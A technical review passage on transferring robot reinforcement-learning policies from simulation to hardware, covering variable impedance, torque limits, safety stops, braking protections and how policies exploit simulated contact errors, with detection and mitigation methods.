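Either event ended the episode, so every path-following episode with plain VICES ended in a violation. The extra rules helped a great deal but did not completely prevent either kind of violation. They also reduced the average reward for opening the door by 38%. The controller needs the exact position and shape of every obstacle, which are readily available in a simulator.

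Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, assumed that some collisions will happen and tried to make them gentle. Their controller estimates external forces on the arm from the motor torques and joint movements, after subtracting the expected force at the hand. It treats an estimate above 1.5 N·m as a collision.

A seven-joint arm can swing its elbow while its hand stays still. A separate virtual spring normally holds the elbow in a preferred posture, and during a collision this spring keeps pressing the arm into the obstacle. The controller of Zhu and colleagues removes the part of this spring's torque that pushes in the direction of the contact. It keeps the hand's own spring and compensates for the disturbance, so the hand can continue its task.

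They tested it on a real Franka arm, using a policy trained in simulation to wipe a whiteboard. A piece of black foam on the board caused the policy to move the arm sideways into a plastic bottle. The estimated contact torque stayed below 5 N·m, compared with 10 N·m for a VICES-style controller. When someone pushed the arm during wiping, the hand strayed less than 1 cm, compared with up to 4 cm for the VICES-style controller. These results come from individual demonstrations, with no reported count of repeated trials.

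The policy never met unexpected arm contact in training, so the protection comes entirely from the controller beneath it.

### Direct torque output

A policy that outputs torques needs no PD or impedance controller, so no controller stiffness limits its force. Chen and colleagues trained such a policy for the Unitree A1, with a torque clamp as the remaining limit. An output of 1 commanded 10 N·m. In the PD policy they used for comparison, with a stiffness of 20 N·m/rad and an action scale of 0.25 rad, the same output commanded 5 N·m from rest at the default pose.

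Chen and colleagues kicked the standing robot downward several times. It fell after the second kick with the PD policy but withstood three with the torque policy, although its body touched the floor on the last. This is weak evidence because the test shows only one sequence of kicks for each policy, and Chen and colleagues note that training with downward kicks could make the PD policy more robust. In simulation, the torque policy learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher reward than PD policies at three other stiffness settings.

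A PD controller adjusts its torque between the policy's decisions, but a directly commanded torque stays constant until the next decision. If a foot comes free of an obstacle and the remaining inertia is 0.02 kg·m², a constant torque of 10 N·m adds 2.5 rad/s to the joint's velocity in the 5 milliseconds between decisions.

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this argument against torque policies, especially for legs in the air, and concludes that such policies should be harder to transfer to real robots. Chen and colleagues expected the same difficulty but did not find it. Their network ran 200 times a second, which left little time for errors to grow.

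The difference was clearer when Jammot and Özdil gave their trained policies observations that were 20 milliseconds old. Policies that set their own gains completed the motion without falling in 93.5% of simulated runs, compared with 65.6% for fixed-gain PD policies and 3.3% for torque policies. The PD controllers still read the current joint angles at every physics step, whereas the torque policies could make corrections only through the network, which received the delayed observations.

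Much of the gap between fixed and learned gains came from how the simulator computed the PD law. With a more stable method, the figures were 89.1% for fixed gains and 91.6% for learned gains. The failure of torque control under delay is the more general result, though it was tested only in simulation.

### Fixed and learned gains in 2026

Fixed-gain PD control remains common for humanoids, for example in the projects that use the 0.25 rule. Jammot and Özdil give the best recent comparison for judging the drawbacks of fixed gains. Their policy can multiply or divide each joint's standard stiffness by up to 3.5, which widens the range of torques it can request by the same factor, although a final clip still limits the torque.

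| Action | Completed without falling | Joint-angle error | Correlation with measured vertical force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gains | 93.0% | 2.91° | 0.73 |
| Fixed gains, doubled stiffness | 96.2% | 2.53° | 0.72 |
| Learned gains | 96.9% | 2.28° | 0.80 |
| Direct torque | 95.4% | 4.48° | 0.82 |

Doubling the stiffness made the bodies follow the motion better but did not make the forces more accurate. A designer who checks only how well a robot tracks its targets can therefore miss a poor choice of gains. The learned policies stiffened joints under load and reduced the ankle's damping before the foot left the ground, which is consistent with the two limits on gains.

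Variable stiffness also remains in use for robot arms. Both *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) and *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) cite VICES. *Impedance Cloning* (Takahashi, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) used human demonstrations instead of trial and error to train a network to imitate the stiffness and the spring's resting point.

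In a wiping task, raising the surface by 1 cm increased the force by 0.13 N with the variable-stiffness method, compared with 0.34 to 0.83 N with fixed-stiffness controllers. A surface 8 cm higher than expected would therefore add about 1 N of force instead of 3 to 7 N. When picking up and placing cups, the method succeeded in 84 of 100 trials, against 74 for fixed stiffness and 82 for another variable-stiffness method that needed ten demonstrations instead of one. The force measurements are stronger evidence for the method than the cup trials, where chance could account for much of the difference.

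SERL's successors have mostly changed how the policy learns. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes HIL-SERL as a continuation of this work that lets a person intervene during training. ConRFT combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and HAPO uses human corrections to steer large pretrained models away from bad motions. A human supervisor can prevent some bad actions but cannot react within a millisecond of contact, so these systems still need a force limit beneath the policy.

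### When the same target produces a different force

A policy trained in simulation learns how much force each target produces there. Suppose the simulated controller has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and the policy sets a target 5 mm inside a surface. The hand presses with 5 N. On the real arm, three differences can change this:

- If joint friction resists the motion with 2 N at the hand, only 3 N reaches the surface.
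- If the real stiffness is 20% higher, the force is 6 N.
- If the software places the target using a position that is 20 milliseconds old, and the hand has been approaching at 0.1 m/s, the target is only 3 mm ahead and the spring pulls with 3 N.

Friction can also stop the arm before it reaches its goal. Near the goal, a policy commands small movements. A 1 mm command produces 1 N, which cannot overcome 2 N of friction. The hand doesn't move, so the policy receives the same observation and outputs the same command again.

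Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) met this problem in *IndustReal* when they transferred assembly policies from simulation to a Franka arm. Their simulated controller ran at 60 Hz and the real one at 1,000 Hz. The policies initially stopped well short of their targets. Developers often add artificial friction and damping to keep simulations stable, and removing these from the simulator solved part of the problem. The team attributed most of the remaining difference to real friction and imperfect gravity compensation.

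Their remedy, the policy-level action integrator (PLAI), changes one line of the deployment code. The usual method adds each action to the hand's current position:

new target = current position + action

PLAI adds it to the previous target:

new target = previous target + action

If the hand is stuck, the target now moves farther away with every action, and the spring pulls harder until the hand moves. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, each action of 0.1 mm adds 0.1 N, so at 60 actions a second the force exceeds 2 N of friction after about a third of a second. The integral term of a PID controller similarly builds up a correction for a persistent error.

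Tang and colleagues tested PLAI on a task in which the hand only has to reach a point in space. In simulation, they added friction or a small error in gravity after training. PLAI kept the final error at about 2 mm in every condition and did better than a PID controller. On the real arm, with 20 trials for each of three goals, the error was also about 2 mm. Franka's impedance controller, given the goal directly without a policy, was off by 4.45 mm.

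These tests show that PLAI improves accuracy in free space. The real robot succeeded in 100 of 120 insertion trials, but the team did not repeat them without the integrator. Most of the failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole, which better positioning alone may not fix.

PLAI also removes the usual method's limit on the spring force when the hand is blocked. In the reaching test, the usual method multiplied actions between −1 and 1 by 10 mm, so the spring could pull with at most 10 N along each axis. With PLAI, the largest horizontal action for peg insertion was 0.6 mm, so the sideways force on a stuck peg could grow by 36 N every second.

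The team therefore used Leaky PLAI for insertion, which limits the distance between the target and the hand. SERL's clip works the same way, but Leaky PLAI applies the limit at the policy's slower rate. Multiplying the published stiffness by the published threshold gives the force bounds, assuming that the thresholds are in metres and apply to each axis separately.

| Part | Horizontal stiffness and threshold | Horizontal bound | Vertical stiffness and threshold | Vertical bound |
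|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegs | 1,000 N/m, 50 mm | 50 N | 100 N/m, 30 mm | 3 N |
| Electrical connectors | 1,000 N/m, 40 mm | 40 N | 100 N/m, 50 mm | 5 N |
| Gears | 300 N/m, 50 mm | 15 N | 300 N/m, 50 mm | 15 N |

The peg settings let the arm hold its sideways position firmly while pushing down gently. But their bound on horizontal force is above the 40 N that Zhu and colleagues treated as the safe limit for the same model of arm. Between updates, the bound is also less strict than SERL's. At 60 Hz the target stays fixed for about 17 milliseconds. If something knocks the hand 10 mm farther from the target in that time, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m adds 10 N.

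## When the robot's own limits and protections differ from the simulator's

Manufacturers build limits into a real robot's motor drives and firmware. When a policy trained in simulation moves to the robot, these limits replace the simulator's and may not match them. Suppose the simulator clips a joint's torque at 20 N·m and the trained policy often commands 60 N·m. The torque on the real joint then depends on how the robot's limit differs from the simulator's.

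| The robot's limit | Example | Torque at the joint |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter | Clips at 15 N·m | 15 N·m, less than in training |
| Looser | Clips at 45 N·m | 45 N·m, 2.25 times the trained torque |
| Absent | No clip | Up to 60 N·m, if the motor can deliver it |
| Equal, with a different response | Stops the robot above 20 N·m | None, or only enough to brake |

A policy that never commanded more than 15 N·m would behave the same in all four cases.

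### Tighter limits

If the robot's limits are tighter than the simulator's, the policy loses torque or speed that it learned to use. KAIST Hound lost 2 m/s of running speed when its training left out the motor's torque-speed envelope.

Manufacturers may also set limits below what the hardware can do, as Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* warns users of its arms. The permitted speed of a Franka joint falls as the joint nears the end of its range. Leaving out an offset term, the formula that Franka Robotics gives amounts to

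maximum speed toward the limit = √(2 × deceleration × remaining range)

up to a fixed maximum. This is the stopping-distance rule from the section on joint limits, solved for speed. With a deceleration of 10 rad/s² and a fixed maximum of 2 rad/s, the joint may move at full speed until it is 0.2 rad from its limit. At 0.05 rad it may move at only 1 rad/s. A simulator with a constant limit of 2 rad/s would allow twice that. Franka Robotics also suggests constant speed limits over a stated range of angles, such as 2 rad/s for the first joint and 1 rad/s for the second, which are easier to copy into a simulator.

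Some limits apply to the whole robot. *ZEST* describes one on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Software adds up the power that all the motors would need, including resistive losses, then selectively cuts torques to keep the total within bounds. Suppose the bound is 1,000 W and each of the four knees pushes with 30 N·m at 10 rad/s, which is within its own limits. Together the knees need 1,200 W before losses, so the software has to cut some torque. A simulator that limits each joint separately would apply the full torque.

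An existing model of Spot was good enough for most of the skills in *ZEST*, but not for repeated backflips. The team therefore added the robot's power limiter to the simulator, so that the policy trained under the same restriction. They also added magnetic saturation, friction and transmission losses, with different efficiencies for driving and braking. The real robot then performed the backflips. Because the team made all these changes together, the result does not show how much the power limiter contributed. Other groups cannot easily repeat the test, because the limiter's details are proprietary.

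A limit can also tighten as a robot ages. *HiFAR* (2025) presents a method for teaching humanoids to get up after a fall, and reports simulated tests with torque limits cut to 85% and 75% of normal. The policy still had a high success rate at 85%, which the paper presents as evidence that the policy can tolerate some motor wear.

### Looser limits

With a looser limit on the robot, the policy's commands can have effects that they never had in training, even though the robot can do everything that the simulated robot could. In the invented example, the simulator applied the same 20 N·m for every command above that value, so the policy had little reason to choose among those commands.

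| Commanded torque | In simulation | On the robot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 N·m | 15 N·m | 15 N·m | 1 |
| 30 N·m | 20 N·m | 30 N·m | 1.5 |
| 60 N·m | 20 N·m | 45 N·m | 2.25 |

If the joint moves a leg with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m², a command of 60 N·m adds about 0.8 rad/s during one 0.02-second policy step in simulation and 1.8 rad/s on the robot. The policy then receives the new speed and may correct for it, but it has had little training with a leg that accelerates so quickly. Tests that use only commands below 20 N·m can miss the problem because those commands produce the same torque in simulation and on the robot. A 20 N·m clip in the robot's software would remove the difference.

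*ZEST* describes a real case where the simulated limits are too tight. In each ankle of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid, two motors together tilt the foot forward and sideways through a linkage. Each motor has a fixed torque limit, but the ankle's torque limits depend on its pose and on how the two motions share the motors.

Suppose each motor can deliver 50 N·m, and in some pose the forward torque is the sum of the two motor torques and the sideways torque is their difference. The ankle can then produce 100 N·m forward with no sideways torque, or 50 N·m in both directions at once. Fixed limits of 50 N·m in each direction are therefore safe but rule out half of the available forward torque. Fixed limits of 100 N·m allow combinations that the motors can't deliver, such as 100 N·m in both directions at once. In another pose, the linkage has different leverage, so the ankle's torque limits change.

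*ZEST* calculated the ankle's limits across its range and found that the fixed limits significantly underestimated the available torque. The paper does not link any hardware failure to this.

Some designers deliberately make the simulated limit tighter than the robot's own. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid called AIREC to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair, and capped its simulated joint speeds at half the hardware limit. They also limited how fast the joint targets could change, with a maximum of 1 rad/s for rotating joints. Because this second limit applied to the targets, the recorded motions they later replayed on the robot already complied with it.

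### Limits missing from the robot

A limit that exists only in the simulator no longer applies when the policy runs on the robot, as happened with the Olympus jumping robot's braking rule. SERL's target clip avoids this problem because it runs in the real arm's controller during training.

Researchers sometimes remove protections for a test. In *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026), learned controllers move the arm of a mini-excavator to target poses. The surrounding software can stop a motion when it detects undesired behaviour, but the team disabled all safety measures in the transfer tests to measure the policies alone. This is a sound approach, but the success rates may not apply to normal operation, where the protections could prevent some failures and interrupt some runs that would have succeeded.

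### Clipping, refusing and stopping

Even if the simulator and the robot have the same limit, they can respond differently when a command exceeds it. A simulator usually clips the command and continues, while a robot may reject the command or shut down.

In simulation, the simulator clipped any torque commanded above the limit of one of AIREC's motors. The real robot instead makes a hard safety stop when a commanded torque or a joint's position error exceeds its rated limit. Miller and colleagues report that these stops were frequent while the robot lowered a 15 kg mannequin into the wheelchair, as the load and the precise movement pushed several joints close to their limits. They found no direct solution.

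The policy received the amount of torque that the simulator had clipped as an input, but its reward had no term for torque, so it had little incentive to use that information to avoid clipping. The reward did cover another of AIREC's protections, an emergency stop that triggers when the robot's zero-moment point, a point on the floor used to measure balance, leaves a 12 cm square. In training, leaving the square ended the episode and subtracted 1,000 from the reward. The policy also received the zero-moment point's position as an input.

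The team replayed recorded motions on the robot instead of running the policy live, so the policy could not respond to events on the hardware. They replayed the motions at a third of the trained speed because the real impedance controller and the simulated PD controller diverged more at higher joint speeds. Slowing a motion to a third of its speed cuts the torque needed for acceleration to a ninth, but the torque needed to hold up a weight stays the same. Slowing down therefore does little for a joint that is near its torque limit because of the load.

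A stop of this kind also interrupted an RB-Y1, a two-armed mobile robot, in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026). The robot was running a program written by an AI agent and overloaded a wrist when it tried to lift a bucket while squatting. The operator told the agent to make the robot stand up before lifting, which solved the problem, and the agent kept this as a rule for later programs.

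Refusing a command is milder than stopping the robot. The robot-side check in *Agentic RSR* (2026) refuses actions that break its limits. If the limit is 10 cm and the policy commands a 12 cm movement, clipping moves the hand 10 cm, while refusing the command leaves it where it is. That paper's agent can then look again and choose another action. A simple neural network could keep repeating the 12 cm command, like a policy does when friction stops its arm.

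Simulators often leave these protections out. *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026) closely copied the real work cell in simulation but omitted its safety devices as irrelevant to the process. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, warns that a policy may fail to react to safety mechanisms that were missing from its simulation.

### Reflex stops on collaborative arms

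Collaborative arms, which work near people, have some of the most sensitive protections. ROS's *Struct Errors*, a reference page for software that controls Franka arms, lists errors for passing a joint limit or virtual wall, moving too fast, and imminent self-collision. It also lists two "reflex" errors, which mean that the arm treated a torque above a threshold as a collision.

According to Franka, users can change the thresholds for detecting contacts and collisions. In one ROS driver, the default lower torque thresholds for acceleration range from 20 N·m at the first two joints to 12 N·m at the last. Some tasks involve enough force to reach these thresholds. For example, a hand that presses on a surface with 40 N, 0.5 m from a joint's axis, puts 20 N·m on that joint. A policy that learned to press this hard in a simulator without a collision reflex could trigger one on the real arm, depending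 on the arm's settings.

A sudden change in the command can also cause an error on the real robot, whereas a simulated PD controller would accept it. An older error list from ROS includes one error for joint targets with discontinuous accelerations and another for commands that would exceed the arm's power limit.

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) reduced the rotations commanded to a Franka Research 3 with a damping factor of 0.1 and clipped the total at 0.25 rad, because large rotation commands could cause controller errors. These changes also made training faster, because random exploration had been adding a lot of noise to the hand's position.

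What the arm does during a reflex varies. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes several options:

- A stop reflex freezes the arm where it was when it detected the hazard.
- An admittance reflex moves the arm in the direction of the outside force.
- A retraction reflex moves the joints a short way back to relieve the contact.
- A zero-gravity reflex supports only the arm's own weight, so a trapped person can push it away.

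The arm then waits for recovery before it returns to normal operation. A policy that adds each action to the previous target, as the PLAI method does, can move the target far from the frozen arm if it keeps running during this wait. The arm would then jump toward the target when control resumes. Limiting the distance between the target and the arm, or resetting the target before restarting, would prevent this.

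Resetting a real robot may also do less than resetting a simulation, which puts the robot and every object back in place. According to the instructions for a physical Franka in *Real2Gym* (2026), the reset command only refreshes the observations. It does not move the arm home or clear a motion fault, and after some faults the program must stop and report that it needs an operator.

### Braking, current and heat

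Many of the protections in motor drives deal with the current that a braking motor sends back to its supply. This current flows when the commanded voltage is lower than the motor's back-EMF, according to the motor-module maker IQ Motion.

When the 60 V joint from the section on motor limits brakes with 100 N·m at 15 rad/s, for example, it absorbs 1,500 W of mechanical power. Its 33.3 A of current turns 1,000 W into heat in the windings, and the other 500 W flows back to the supply. A battery can usually absorb that power if it isn't full. But if the supply accepts no current and the circuit has only a 2-millifarad capacitor to store the energy, the voltage rises from 60 to about 93 V in 10 milliseconds.

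A drive may shut down to protect itself from such a surge. Motor controllers from ODrive, another maker, report an error when the current flowing back into the supply exceeds a set value. This can happen if the brake resistor, which turns surplus energy into heat, is disabled or too weak.

Controllers from mjbots have an optional setting that limits the power returned to the supply. The controller dissipates the excess in the motor's windings by adding d-axis current, which produces heat without torque. This protects the supply but makes the motor hotter, and it works only while the motor is below its current limit. The example joint is already at that limit, so the setting could not protect the supply at that moment.

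Training in simulation can miss motor overheating because episodes for legged robots and humanoids often last only 10 to 20 seconds and seldom include a temperature model. Heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, so a motor that produces twice the torque heats about four times as fast. A policy can therefore learn a posture that works for a whole episode but overheats a motor after several minutes, at which point the drive may reduce torque or shut off.

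Like a torque limit, each of these protections depends on what the motors do, but a simulator that only clips torque never simulates a shutdown. Training in that simulator rewards a hard landing in which the motor reaches its limit as much as any other landing that keeps the robot upright.

### OmniXtreme on the Unitree G1

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on training a policy for these protections. In *OmniXtreme*, they taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to perform flips, handsprings and breakdancing. They first trained one large network to imitate a collection of specialist policies. They then froze it and, in a simulator with more realistic motors, used reinforcement learning to train a smaller network that corrects its actions.

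The simulated torque limit depended on speed and on whether the motor was driving or braking. For the knee motor, it was 111 N·m when driving and 131 N·m when braking, up to 14.5 rad/s. Both limits then fell linearly to zero at 22.7 rad/s. At high speed, this restricts braking torque more than Isaac Lab's DC motor model does. The simulator subtracted friction after clipping the torque.

The torque limit still allowed very hard braking. At 14.5 rad/s, 131 N·m absorbs 1,900 W. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty on negative mechanical power, which is torque times speed when the motor is braking. It applied only to the knees, which take high braking loads on landing:

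penalty = 10 × ((braking power − 150 W) / 500 W)²

Braking below 150 W carried no penalty. At about 500 W, the penalty for one knee was 5, equal to the reward for tracking the motion perfectly for one step. At 650 W, the penalty was 10.

On the real robot, 143 of 157 trials across 24 motions succeeded (91.08%). The team counted a trial as a failure if someone had to intervene or a safety mechanism ended it.

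| Skill | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Flips | 55 | 96.36% |
| Martial arts | 30 | 93.33% |
| Handsprings | 35 | 88.57% |
| Breakdancing | 22 | 86.36% |
| Acrobatics | 15 | 80.00% |

Wang and colleagues also added the parts of their second training stage one at a time and ran each version on the robot.

| Skill | Base network only | Motor limits added | Wider randomisation added | Power penalty added |
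|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Unstable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Breakdancing | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Acrobatics | Consistent failure | Unstable | Failures mainly from power protection | Stable |

The motor limits were enough for flips, but acrobatics kept triggering the robot's power protection until the team added the braking penalty. This is good evidence that a torque limit alone does not teach a policy to avoid these shutdowns.

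However, the team graded this comparison qualitatively and gave no trial counts for it. Even the full method, rated "stable", failed in 3 of 15 acrobatics trials. The version with motor limits also introduced the correcting network, so some of the improvement in flips may have come from the extra training. Because the power penalty was always added last, the comparison does not show how well it works without the wider randomisation.

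Most of the remaining failures happened during violent landings. The motions worked reliably in simulation, but on the robot they triggered protections against overcurrent, excess power or low battery voltage. Wang and colleagues conclude that the simulator needs a better model of how torque, speed, current and battery voltage affect one another.

A calculation with the 60 V joint suggests one reason the penalty could not prevent every shutdown. At 1 rad/s, braking with 100 N·m absorbs 100 W, which is below the penalty's threshold, but the motor still needs its full 33.3 A. Driving that current takes 30 V. The back-EMF supplies 3 V and the battery supplies the other 27 V, which at 33.3 A is 900 W. Braking can therefore overload the battery at low speed and push energy back into it at high speed, but a penalty on mechanical power discourages only the high-speed case.

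### The same command with different tracking

A robot can also respond differently from the simulator without reaching any limit, if its low-level controller follows commands less accurately than the simulated one. *ZEST* tested one cause of this on the Unitree G1, whose waist and ankle linkages change how much inertia the motors add to each joint. The paper compared policies trained with a model that included this effect against policies trained with a model that ignored it, using the same formula to set the PD gains from each model.

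Both sets of policies did about equally well in simulation. On the robot, those trained with the linkage model reliably performed a cartwheel, a table-tennis routine and a climb down from a box, while the others consistently failed at all three. The error affected both the simulated inertia and the real robot's gains, so the test does not show which caused the failures.

In *HuGo*, Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write short programs that set a G1 humanoid's walking speed, hand positions and body height. A separate neural network, which they did not retrain, turns these commands into targets for the joint controller. The programs are therefore the policy, and the network is part of the control layer beneath it.

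The accuracy of that network mattered even in simulation. When the robot had to lift a box, the programs often swept its hands against the sides. One low-level network followed the hand commands closely enough that the hands only brushed the box, and the success rate was 75.9%. With another network, SONIC, which had a tracking error of 4 cm, the hands knocked the box off its stand, and the success rate was 24.9%. Adding a short hint about the geometry to the language model's instructions raised the rate with SONIC to 72.3%, so a better program could make up for most of the tracking error.

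The team then ran each program 15 times on a real G1 with SONIC. The best button-pressing program succeeded in 93.3% of trials and the best box-lifting program in 66.7%, both close to their simulated results. Another button-pressing program fell from 90% in simulation to 20% on the robot. Choi and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to differences in low-level tracking and contact. The real robot followed slow walking commands less reliably, and boxes slipped from its hands more often.

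With the failed button program, the real robot walked to the right place, but its hand stopped a few centimetres short of the button, which did not happen in simulation. The language model used recordings of the real trials to move the program's target slightly past the button. It later increased this margin and made the robot press for longer. The success rate rose from 20% to 50%, then 60%, then 90%.

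Correcting for the shortfall restored the program's performance without any change to the low-level network, which is strong evidence that the shortfall caused most of the failures. The final score of 90% is less certain, because each revised program had only ten trials and the team kept a revision only if it scored higher than the one before, which favours lucky results. The larger margin is also specific to this robot and controller. With a controller that reached its targets accurately, the same program would push the hand farther into the button than necessary.

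## Policies that exploit errors in simulated contact

A simulator also has to stop solid objects from passing through each other. This is an embedded constraint, like a torque limit, but the physics engine enforces it only approximately, whereas clipping enforces a torque limit exactly. A policy can earn reward by exploiting the error, for example by pressing a peg slightly into the wall of its hole, and then fail on a real robot, where the peg can't enter the wall.

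### How a simulator computes contact

Real contact forces come from repulsion between atoms and from microscopic roughness, which no robot simulator can model in detail. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that practical models reproduce only two effects of contact: surfaces do not pass through each other, and sliding loses energy.

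In each time step, collision detection first finds the pairs of bodies that touch or nearly touch. For each pair it computes the distance between them (negative if they overlap), the points where a force would act, and the direction of that force. The contact solver then computes the forces. For one object on a fixed floor, the vertical velocity at the end of the step is

v = v_free + f × h / m

where v_free is the velocity that the object would have without the contact, f the contact force, h the time step and m the mass. With several contacts, a matrix replaces 1/m, because a force at one contact also changes the velocity at the others. The solver looks for a force that satisfies

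f ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, f × v = 0

The simulated contact force f between an object and the floor must meet three conditions: the floor can push but not pull, the object cannot move into the floor, and the force is zero if the object is leaving. Suppose a 1 kg block rests on the floor and the simulation step is 4 milliseconds. Gravity alone would give the block a downward speed of 0.039 m/s by the end of the step. Only the force that cancels this speed meets all three conditions, so f = 1 × 0.039 / 0.004 ≈ 9.8 N, which is the block's weight. Friction adds a sideways force of at most μ × f, where μ is the friction coefficient.

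Exact contact models are slow and difficult to solve when many contacts interact, so most simulators for robot learning use simplified ("regularised") models. Beker and colleagues call these the default choice for reinforcement learning, where thousands of simulations run at once, but recommend exact models for grasping and other tasks that depend on static friction.

These conditions keep separate bodies apart, but bodies can still overlap, which engineers call interpenetration. MuJoCo treats contact as soft and removes an overlap over several steps. PhysX removes it within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the engines by placing a simulated 10 g can inside the floor of a basket and measuring how fast it came out.

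| Engine | Speed from a 10 mm overlap (m/s) | Speed from a 20 mm overlap (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, default settings | 0.24 | 1.05 |
| Bullet, default settings | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| PhysX, settings of the RoboTwin benchmark | 0.04 | 4.20 |

(Bullet adds a thin margin to every shape, so its overlaps were 2 mm deeper.) When PhysX was limited to removing overlap at 1 m/s, the can left the 20 mm overlap at 1.24 m/s.

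### What the approximations get wrong

Simulated contacts can give a robot extra room because they yield under load. MuJoCo computes this yielding with the same formula it uses for joint stops. With the values from the joint-stop example, an impedance of 0.9 and a stiffness of 2,500 per second squared, and a hand with an effective mass of 3 kg, pressing a peg sideways with 40 N pushes it about 0.5 mm into the wall. If the hole is only 0.5 mm wider than the peg, this doubles the clearance. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns of this effect in tight insertion, where soft contact can let a simulated part slide into place when the real part would bind.

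Friction has errors of its own. An exact model handles the gap between two surfaces separately from the sliding along them. A common simplification, the convex relaxation, instead requires the whole contact force to be perpendicular to the whole contact velocity. For an object that slides at speed s and separates at speed v, this means

f × v − μ × f × s = 0

so v = μ × s. A sliding object has to rise off the surface. With μ at 0.5 and a sliding speed of 0.1 m/s, it rises at 0.05 m/s, or 0.2 mm in a 4-millisecond step. MuJoCo's softness changes the exact amount. Regularised friction also needs a little slip before it produces any force, so an object that should stay still in a gripper slowly creeps.

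According to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), Bullet's solver may return a solution that has not converged when it reaches its maximum number of iterations, and a simulated spring and damper then correct the remaining error.

A simulator can suddenly add energy when it separates overlapping objects. To remove a 20 mm overlap in one 4 ms step, PhysX has to move the object at 5 m/s. That energy doesn't come from a motor, and real objects could not have overlapped in the first place.

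Some errors arise when the simulator generates contact points, before the solver runs. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for this step, none of which gave correct results in every test. Even a perfect solver would not correct these errors, because it computes its response from the contact points it is given.

Reinforcement learning tends to find such errors when exploiting them increases reward. Reward gained through overlap counts as much as reward gained through skill. Training also produces a huge number of attempts. If a trick works by accident in one episode out of 10,000, an engineer who watches a few dozen episodes will probably never see it. But 4,000 simulated robots running ten-second episodes will produce it about once every 25 seconds of simulated time, and each success makes the actions that led to it more likely.

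*Physical AI* lists three errors that a policy can learn to exploit: interpenetration, false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. The time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and contact softness determine which of these errors are available to the policy.

### Exploiting an error and merely meeting one

The best-described exploits are old ones from experiments that evolved simulated creatures by mutation and selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' anecdotes about them. In one experiment, creatures selected for jumping exploited a bug in the collision code. In another, the simulator used a larger time step for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and the large time step let them sink into the ground. The collision code then pushed them out, and the resulting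 vibration moved them along the ground. The legged-locomotion survey describes a similar case in reinforcement learning, in which a humanoid glides along the floor by shaking its joints.

*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes robot-arm policies trained in simulation to put a rod in a hole, fit a gear and thread a nut onto a bolt. On all the tasks, policies that grasped cleanly and inserted directly worked better on the real robot than policies that exploited the simulator's contact dynamics. The paper reports this as an observation and gives no success rates for the two groups.

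In one failure, the policy kept dropping the nut onto the bolt and flipping it over instead of seating it. This looks like a contact exploit but probably was not one. The team suspected the reward, which required a particular side of the nut to face up even though both sides were the same. After the team removed this requirement and retuned the action scaling, the resulting policy completed the task.

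A policy can also fail on the robot because of errors in simulated contact that it did not exploit. *RoboPSer* (2026) trained policies to spin a pen with a robot hand, using a simulator whose motors, delays and contacts the team had calibrated against the real hand. The policies failed in all 50 trials on each of ten tasks when copied directly to the robot. The paper suggests that fast spinning amplifies small errors in friction, contact and timing, but reports no exploit. Failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that a policy was exploiting the simulator.

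Two tests can help show whether a policy exploits a contact error or encounters it by accident. Engineers can correct the error and run the policy again. If the score falls sharply, the policy was probably relying on the error. They can also compare how often the error occurs with the trained policy and with a simple scripted controller on the same task. The scripted controller isn't trained to maximise a reward, so similar rates suggest that the task itself leads to the error.

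### IndustReal's simulation-aware policy update

*IndustReal*, a robotic assembly project, addressed the exploitation of contact errors during training. Tang and colleagues trained a simulated Franka arm to insert pegs into holes 0.5 to 0.6 mm wider than the pegs. They considered some overlap between simulated parts unavoidable at the speeds that training requires. With only their general training methods, the insertion policies succeeded about 12% of the time.

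One of their three additions was the simulation-aware policy update, which checks each episode for overlap before the algorithm learns from it:

1. Sample 1,000 points on or inside the plug (the part to insert).
2. Move these points to the plug's current position relative to the socket.
3. Find the closest point on the socket for each one.
4. If a point lies inside the socket's material, calculate how deep it is.
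5. Record the greatest depth, d.

If d is above 1 mm, the algorithm discards the episode's return. Otherwise, it multiplies the return by

1 − tanh(d / ε)

where ε sets how quickly the weight falls. The next table shows the weights for the full method and for the three simpler versions that the team tested, with ε set to 1 mm for illustration.

| Deepest overlap | No correction | Filter only | Weight only | Filter and weight |
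|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 mm | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 mm | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 mm | 1 | Discarded | 0.09 | Discarded |

The weighting makes overlap an explicit constraint, but it discourages overlap only when returns are positive. Multiplying a return of −10 by 0.28, for example, raises it to −2.8. *IndustReal*'s distance reward is the negative logarithm of the plug's average distance from its goal. Assuming the calculation uses metres, the reward is positive whenever that distance is below 1 m, so the weighting should work as intended in that range.

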